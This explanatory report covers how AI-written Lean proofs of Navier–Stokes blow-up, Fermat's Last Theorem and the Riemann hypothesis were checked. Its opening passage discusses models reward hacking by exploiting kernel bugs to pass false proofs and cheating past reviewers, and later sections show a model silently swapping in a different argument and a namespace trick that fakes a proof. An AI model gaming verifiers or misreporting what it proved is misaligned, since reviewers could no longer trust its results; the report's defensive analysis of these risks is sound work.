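A kernel bug could be especially harmful during reinforcement learning, because a model that came across one could be rewarded for false proofs and would then learn to produce more of them.

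On December 3, 2026, Breitner reported not yet having seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. This is one person's experience, though Breitner would probably hear of a real case. The LessWrong post is less reassuring about what happens inside companies, noting that OpenAI may have found all of its Lean bugs deliberately or may have discovered some when a model was gaming its training.

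Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes comparator and experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects reinforcement learning to keep producing models that cheat, and thinks some of their tricks will get past human reviewers. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks exploits are hard to hide, because they need unusual commands that stand out in the code, and because reviewers can export the proof and examine it without running anything the attacker wrote.

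## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the gap between Lean code and written argument

A false theorem is now unlikely to pass Lean's several independent checkers. But mathematicians mostly read papers, and when a model translates a paper into Lean, Lean checks only the translation, so the paper can still contain mistakes that the Lean code does not. The best-known case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published on September 8, 2026.

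### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the causes: pressure differences, viscosity and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow in three dimensions that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

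The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000, and a proof of any one of four statements settles it. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D are that a flow can blow up, or stop being smooth, in those two settings if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest moving, and a vortex then spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

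The proof needs the force because a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it. A and C could both be true, so the proof leaves open whether blow-up can happen without a force. In November the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a readable but incomplete proof of unforced blow-up, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI did prove unforced blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and that result is easy to confuse with the Navier–Stokes one.

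A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes argument 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then produced the Lean version in 17 hours. A reader who has both the paper and the code can ask three things:

- Is the theorem in the Lean code true?
- Does it match the theorem in the paper?
- Is the argument in the paper correct?

Lean's kernel settles only the first question, and the answer is yes. Somebody has to read both statements to answer the second. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) take up the third in their critique, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but they found places where the Lean proof differs from OpenAI's written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code can't show it is right.

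### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Their simplest example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

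The user asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. In Lean, a proof of this kind can be as short as:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
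  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` confirms the factorization by multiplying it out. It would fail on the user's factorization, so no faithful translation of the argument could compile. The model could either replace the argument or refuse the request. Anyone who heard only that the proof had "compiled in Lean" might well conclude that the user's version was correct.

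A model can also change a correct argument when translating it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a proof that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is nonnegative for every symmetric matrix A. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step and instead uses the fact that tr(A²) is the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which are squares because aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Both proofs are correct, but checking the Lean proof does not verify the written one.

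These substitutions happen because a model revises its proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the result with the original. If the original contains a mistake, this process pushes the model towards a different argument, because Lean will never accept the mistaken one.

### Four derivatives on paper, five in Lean

One of the discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns smooth functions on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined, and the operator

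N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂,

which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. Given a function F whose average is zero, the lemma reverses N. It finds the function N⁻¹F, also with average zero, that N turns into F, and it limits how large that function can be. If ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F and its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
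| Paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

The constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. The paper's bound is stronger because it needs control of only four extra derivatives of F, and the Lean bound does not imply it.

Writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k = (k₁, k₂) of integers, shows where the fifth derivative comes from. N multiplies each wave by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so reversing N means dividing by that number. That expression can be close to zero, as with the pair (12, −5), where it is about −0.03. The paper uses the fact that the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, which is one power of |k|. Taking m derivatives of the result can add another m powers.

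In the other direction, each additional bounded derivative of F makes the waves in F shrink faster by one power of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves in the answer shrink like the third power of 1/(1 + |k|), because m + 4 − m − 1 = 3, and the sum over all the waves is finite. The Lean proof uses the same argument, but its auxiliary theorem gives fourth-power decay, so it needs m + 5 bounded derivatives.

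The paper's count is right. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above the second, so the third is enough. Lean never checked the stronger bound, but a reader can confirm it in a few minutes, given the limit on how much the division enlarges a wave. The difference may not matter to the rest of the proof, because all derivatives of a smooth function on a torus are bounded. It would matter only if a later step needed the exact number.

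Bastounis and colleagues also describe a more substantial discrepancy, in a proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. The Lean code bounds a term involving pressure differently from the paper, with an extra quantity that depends on how fast the velocity varies in space. The paper's proof also cites a known theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to express pressure in terms of velocity. The Lean proof uses different inequalities that don't need this theorem, so Lean has not checked that part of the paper's argument.

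Bastounis and colleagues are right that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. The code is still some evidence for the written proof, because it shows that the conclusion is true and because a model that had the paper as a guide found a proof. But the polynomial example shows how weak such evidence can be, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other.

### Why faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

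The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation is, in general, even harder than the halting problem.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of these polynomials, p, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is school algebra, but if no such n exists, r is undefined and the identity doesn't refer to any number. They require a faithful translator to detect this and refuse to translate.

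Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution, so the n in the textbook does not exist. A model could still define it in Lean with `sInf`, a Mathlib function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

The flaw is easy to see for this polynomial, but no method works for all polynomials. For a given n, a program can search for a solution, and it will find one if one exists and run forever if not. Someone who could solve the halting problem would know in advance which searches end, so they could test any single n. They would still have to test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would never finish if every n had a solution. The proof needs polynomials with at least nine unknowns besides n. Bastounis and colleagues get problems any number of levels above the halting problem by making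 the definition of n more complicated.

The theorem is about a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, so it doesn't predict how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem in general, but a program that counts to ten and exits clearly halts. An author who defines "the smallest n such that…" can normally prove that such an n exists, and a translator can require that proof. If it is missing, the translator can state the existence of n as a separate lemma and leave it unproved with a `sorry`. This seems faithful enough, and it doesn't involve solving anything undecidable.

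Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator may have to report that it could not determine whether a faithful translation exists, and they plan to publish designs for trustworthy translators later. Their theorem also has little to do with the discrepancies they found in the Navier–Stokes proof, which do not involve objects that might fail to exist. The discrepancies arose because a model was free to change the argument.

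### The October release in numbers

On October 6, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released the mathematics papers mentioned in the first section. Published figures vary, largely because people counted different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives 722 papers on 372 problems. The three withdrawals left 719 papers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports more than 350 findings, which must be a count of results. The figure of 377 that Torres cites from *Quanta Magazine* must also be a count of results, although it is unclear why it is five higher than Retraction Watch's 372.

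The numbers for Lean code also differ. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 300 formalized main results for 719 papers, or 42%. *On mass-produced math*, a review by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), gives the same percentage. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, puts the share at about 45% of 722 papers, or roughly 325. He was writing five weeks later and counted papers with any Lean code. OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations, so the share may also have grown.

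Lean code accompanying a paper does not always check the main result. Buzzard also reports 290 theorems with Lean code, presumably because some papers share a theorem. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in commutative algebra. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. A reader posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

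OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company released the papers before some of the formalizations were complete. OpenAI's figure of 300 may exclude partial formalizations, which would help explain why Buzzard's is higher.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that many of the papers still lacked this confirmation, although Buzzard had no reason to expect the checks to fail. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people were treating the problems as solved on the day the papers appeared. He argues that believing a result because Lean accepted it is close to an appeal to authority, and that mathematicians should also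 work through the argument until it convinces them.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong with a Lean definition equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ are both 0. Lean still compiles the code because it only defines the statement, without proving it.

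A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which nobody will be able to prove. Suppose a model repaired the definition by adding the condition a > c. This rules out the case where all three numbers are 0, and the new statement is true, but only because aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and the file might still have Fermat's name on it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about an earlier OpenAI release, calls such a theorem "true and off target".

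### How to catch a bad translation

The most direct remedy is for an expert to read the formal statement. Anyone who knows Lean would notice the missing condition in Buzzard's example, or that the main theorem is absent. For Lean's benchmark lean-eval, people review each statement before it enters the benchmark, and comparator then checks the submitted proofs against the approved version.

Expert review becomes much harder when a statement depends on many new definitions. According to Xena, a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who has checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard considers the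 existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, that group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too loose could make the theorem easier to prove. Experts also miss things in short statements, as the geometry translations showed.

Test lemmas, which AlphaProof Nexus used for integer sequences, catch wrong definitions but not a theorem that is too weak. In the textbook example, a suitable test lemma would be that x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has no solution for the value Lean assigned to n. That value is 0, and x₁ = x₂ = 0 is a solution, so the lemma is false, which reveals the mistake.

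Translating the Lean code back into words lets mathematicians who do not know Lean compare it with the original. Doing this for each lemma would reveal that the paper and the code use different numbers of derivatives in Lemma 8.6. But the translation back can also hide a mistake. Buzzard's false statement becomes "for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and would read this as a correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bastounis and colleagues add that someone would have to verify the second translation too.

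Models can do some of this comparison, with mixed results so far. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether Lemma 8.6 matched its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes, although they had told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. Meta relied mainly on models to check the meaning of its Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who went through the formalized statements could not find one without a fatal error.

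A list of discrepancies between the paper and the Lean proof is probably most useful as a guide for referees checking the written argument. They can read quickly where the two take the same steps. Where the steps differ, as in the pressure bound, Lean has not checked the paper's reasoning, so referees have to check it themselves.

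## Checking the machine-written proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI published a paper alongside its Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so mathematicians can referee the written argument. Two other Lean proofs from 2026 are far too long to referee by reading. In August, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following an argument known since the 1990s. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Reading it at one line per second without breaks would take more than six months.

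### Fermat's Last Theorem, from a known proof

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Two months into checking an earlier version, a reviewer had asked about a step that turned out to have a gap, and Wiles needed a year to fix it. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a community project to formalize a proof in Lean, with funding for five years. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get with the same task. Claude's run began on August 7, 2026.

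The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive integers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5. The equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) then defines an elliptic curve with unusual properties, called the Frey curve. Wiles's work shows that this curve must be modular, which means that a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions the equation has modulo each prime. A theorem by Ken Ribet then gives a second modular form of a particularly simple kind, with weight 2 and level 2. Ribet's theorem applies only if certain symmetries of the curve do not split into simpler pieces, which follows from work by Barry Mazur. No modular form of weight 2 and level 2 exists, so the supposed solution cannot exist either.

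According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude proved these deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. On the sixth day, after a remark from a human reviewer, one agent reread the finished part and found that it followed an argument Mazur published in 1977, not the 1978 one that people usually cite. The Lean code therefore proves Fermat's theorem without checking every published step, much as in the Navier–Stokes case.

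### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that Claude's first few attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Work from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

The usual way to share such a project is to keep all the files in one place and let everybody fill in the `sorry`s. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, did this with about 30,000 agents and a 500-page textbook on combinatorics. It worked, but every change had to wait in a single queue and often no longer fitted the rest of the code when its turn came.

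Peng's team switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's Columbia group had built. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it. A proof may rely on other statements on the platform, even unproved ones, and Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch.

Their main example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, and if you choose more than half of them, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. On a square, for instance, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others. The proof-sketch combines three main lemmas about matrices, which here are tables recording which corners are neighbours:

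- A certain matrix for the whole cube has √n as half of its eigenvalues, numbers that measure how far a matrix stretches certain vectors.
- If you delete the rows and columns of fewer than half the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- The largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest number of neighbours.

The theorem follows immediately from three lemmas, which three agents can prove at the same time without loading the main proof. Once all the lemmas have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved. An agent can also post a disproof. In this project, one agent relied on a lemma that lacked a boundary condition, and a second agent disproved that lemma. The first agent then added the condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

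For Fermat's theorem, the same links formed a tree of tens of thousands of statements. An agent with no memory of earlier work could look up which statements were still open and pick one. It could also search plain-language descriptions to check whether somebody had already proved what it needed.

DAPLab, the Columbia lab to which Peng belongs, concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the models do. The failed attempts are some evidence for this, but they were not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, for Prove2Me's other projects, they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models. Still, the cost fell sharply. A few months after Gloeckle and colleagues spent around $100,000 on 130,000 lines, six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total.

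### Eleven days in August

Dozens of Claude agents wrote statements, reviewed each other's statements and proved them. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had estimated at weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

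The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent realized that it had approved a false lemma. The lemma concerned two maps that become equal when each is followed by multiplication by a number r, and the agent had wrongly concluded that the maps were equal. Similarly, doubling 1 and doubling 7 on a twelve-hour clock both give 2, though 1 and 7 are different. Another agent had objected, and the first one posted a correction.

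A false lemma can't produce a false theorem here, because nobody can prove the lemma. But everything that depends on it remains unproved, so finding the error late could have delayed the work by days.

The agents proved the last open statement at about 10 p.m. on August 17. By then they had proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, and had produced about six billion tokens. The code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, although about 2.5 million of its lines are boilerplate.

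### What "Proved" meant on the platform

When a team member asked whether the whole theorem was now in Lean, a Claude agent answered cautiously. The platform checks the proof of one statement at a time and assumes that any other statements the proof relies on are true. If the proof of A relied on B and the proof of B relied on A, each could pass separately even if both statements were false.

The agents planned to recheck the work outside the platform by recompiling the whole tree, comparing every proof with its statement, looking for extra axioms and confirming that no theorem depended on itself. The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Comparator confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib, and nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it.

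People therefore need to read only one of the 29,511 statements to know what the code proves. If Claude had defined modular forms wrongly but still completed the proof, the proof of Fermat's theorem would still be valid. The error would matter to anyone reusing the intermediate results, because a theorem labelled "Mazur" might not be Mazur's theorem. Buzzard, who reviewed the proof, considers such machine-written code robust enough to build on. Anthropic notes that most of it is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

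### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. It extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, that error is about as small as possible.

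Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after months of work with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, explains that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, while the rest contain the proof. The claim consists of five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ….

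Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, so Alpöge published only the Lean code. Even Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics Claude had used, and nobody could referee the proof in the usual way. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted on Xena four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in order for this proof.

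### Does the statement match?

Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is equivalent to this one:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that for every complex number s, if s is not 1, s is not −2(k + 1) for any natural number k, and zeta of s is zero, then the real part of s is one half. Since ℕ includes 0, k + 1 can be any whole number from 1 upwards, so the second condition excludes exactly the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The first condition prevents that arbitrary value from affecting the hypothesis.

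The reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is defined correctly. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so the reader doesn't have to work through the definition.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the human work behind these definitions in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a faulty definition of L-functions. They also published their statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

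### Does the code compile?

The library is so large that the computer quickly ran out of memory when Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof. Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic had provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard recommends compiling in a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in the file, and these could in theory delete the user's files.

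Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. He used Lean 4.33.1, which included the August fixes to the kernel. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, got the same result (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code.

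### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile and contain a theorem with the right name without proving the right thing. The following four lines, for example, seem to prove the Riemann hypothesis:

```
namespace Shortcut
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := 2 = 2
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := rfl
end Shortcut
```

Inside the namespace `Shortcut`, `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the new definition in the second line, which is just the statement that 2 equals 2. The third line therefore proves only that, although it looks legitimate and `#print axioms` would list no axioms for it. A reader could easily miss such a redefinition in 17 million lines, though they would notice it in these four.

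The community therefore wrote a challenge file. It contains the five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's library can change the meaning of its terms. Comparator then checks whether each theorem in the library exactly matches its statement in the challenge file, including every definition the statement uses. In the example above, it would find that the two definitions of `RiemannHypothesis` differ, since only one concerns the zeta function.

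Both files depend on Mathlib, which somebody could also have tampered with. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte.

Adding an axiom would be another way to cheat. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and no file outside Lean's core declares an axiom.

Comparator was still running when Sutherland last updated the page that day, at 22:05 UTC, but it had already passed the statement comparison and the axiom check. The checker con-leche has its own program for comparing statements, which had confirmed all five theorems at 21:19. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that both tools agreed.

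### Does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

To answer the last question, Sutherland exported the proof as plain data, which checkers can read without running any of Alpöge's code. The export is 7.7 gigabytes when compressed and about 62 gigabytes when unpacked. The challenge file, exported in the same way, takes up 0.35 gigabytes. These were the results at 22:05 UTC on November 20:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
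|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | all 175,187 compiled files | accepted at about 18:17 |
| nanoda | the export | accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | the export | accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | all 175,187 compiled files | accepted at about 21:55 |
| Lean's official kernel | the export | still running on a single thread |
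| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | the export | declined |

Five of the files initially made lean4lean stop because their calculations exceeded its default number of steps. They passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

"Declined" in the last row means that the checker stopped without a verdict, not that it rejected the proof. Alpöge's proof uses a reflexive inductive type, one whose members can be built from a function that returns other members of the same type. An example is a tree in which every node has infinitely many branches, one for each natural number. A node of this tree is a function that takes a natural number and returns a smaller tree. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support the particular type in Alpöge's proof, but the latest con-leche does.

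The checker con-leche can safely decline a proof rather than guess, because its consistency theorem covers only the proofs it accepts. Its developers can therefore leave out a difficult feature and add it later. Until then, the checker is less useful but no less reliable.

Claude wrote most of the proof and, under supervision, wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who distrusts Claude can still rely on nanoda or the other checkers that third parties contributed. They can also repeat the checks themselves, using the exported files that Sutherland published with digital fingerprints that reveal any alteration. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes four minutes on a large machine.

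On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in the proof. By then the official kernel and con-ron had accepted it too.

### A proof less than half a percent as long

Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the length of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000.

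The shorter proof is also easier to check. Rubinstein ran comparator in its most thorough mode on the compact edition, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. De Moura explains that one of the six, a special build of the official kernel, stops when its memory becomes corrupted instead of continuing with a wrong answer. Con-leche and con-ron also ran, and neither declined the proof this time.

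The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a weak guide to the theorem's difficulty. Claude's first version was long because nobody had yet shortened it. A determined specialist could read 76,000 lines, but compact Lean code is a poor way to learn the ideas.

### Explaining a proof that nobody has read

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, outlines the proof in three steps.

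The first step takes a weighted count of primes and their powers up to x and subtracts its expected value. The proof shows that certain combinations of these differences never rise much above √x throughout some very long ranges, each running from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. The second step uses analysis to show that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would push these combinations above this limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. If s is one of the zeros that the hypothesis is about, so is 1 − s. A zero with real part less than ½ would therefore have a partner with real part greater than ½, which the second step has ruled out.

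Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts (each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another) and a large part of modern number theory. The second and third steps are much more familiar. In the guide's project, Lean checked them separately, with the result of the first step as an explicit hypothesis, so a mathematician can study them without studying the first step.

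Rubinstein has begun a longer account with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft of November 22 derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright, but Lean has checked the complete argument, so the gaps are only in the explanation.

Mathematicians can use the theorem before anyone understands the proof. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers was guaranteed to be both fast and correct if the Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions, and that guarantee no longer depends on anything unproved. But mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can apply elsewhere, and machine confirmation that a proof is correct doesn't help them do that. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas, and that Terence Tao puts the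 proof at the least "digested" end of a range of recent AI results.

A readable proof isn't necessarily easier to trust. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

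### Definitions too long to review

The audit of the Riemann proof went quickly partly because Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom proved, is instead in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check.

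Comparator is little help with this, because a challenge file for the classification would have to contain the same 5,600 lines, and comparator would only confirm that the two copies agree. Test lemmas could catch some mistakes. For instance, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a proof that Axiom's version has the same number would be reassuring. Such a proof is much harder for the largest sporadic group, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

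Prove2Me tries to reduce the reading in a different way. Before a project starts, the person in charge must confirm each important statement individually, with the help of a model that translates the Lean code back into words without having seen the original source. For one Erdős problem, the model flagged that the statement includes the case n = 0. A similar note would have exposed the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose error came from zero. The method still depends on the model catching such details, and checking 5,600 lines of definitions this way would take great patience.

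## Programs written and proved correct by models, from lean-zip to systems software

Before a model can prove a program correct, someone has to describe in logic what the program should do. Most programs have no such description, whereas mathematicians agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone proved it.

### The maximum of a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

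```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold before the program runs. Here, the list must not be empty. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes: the result m is in the list, and no number in the list is larger. These three lines are the specification. Logicians write the same idea as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds and the program C runs, Q holds afterwards.

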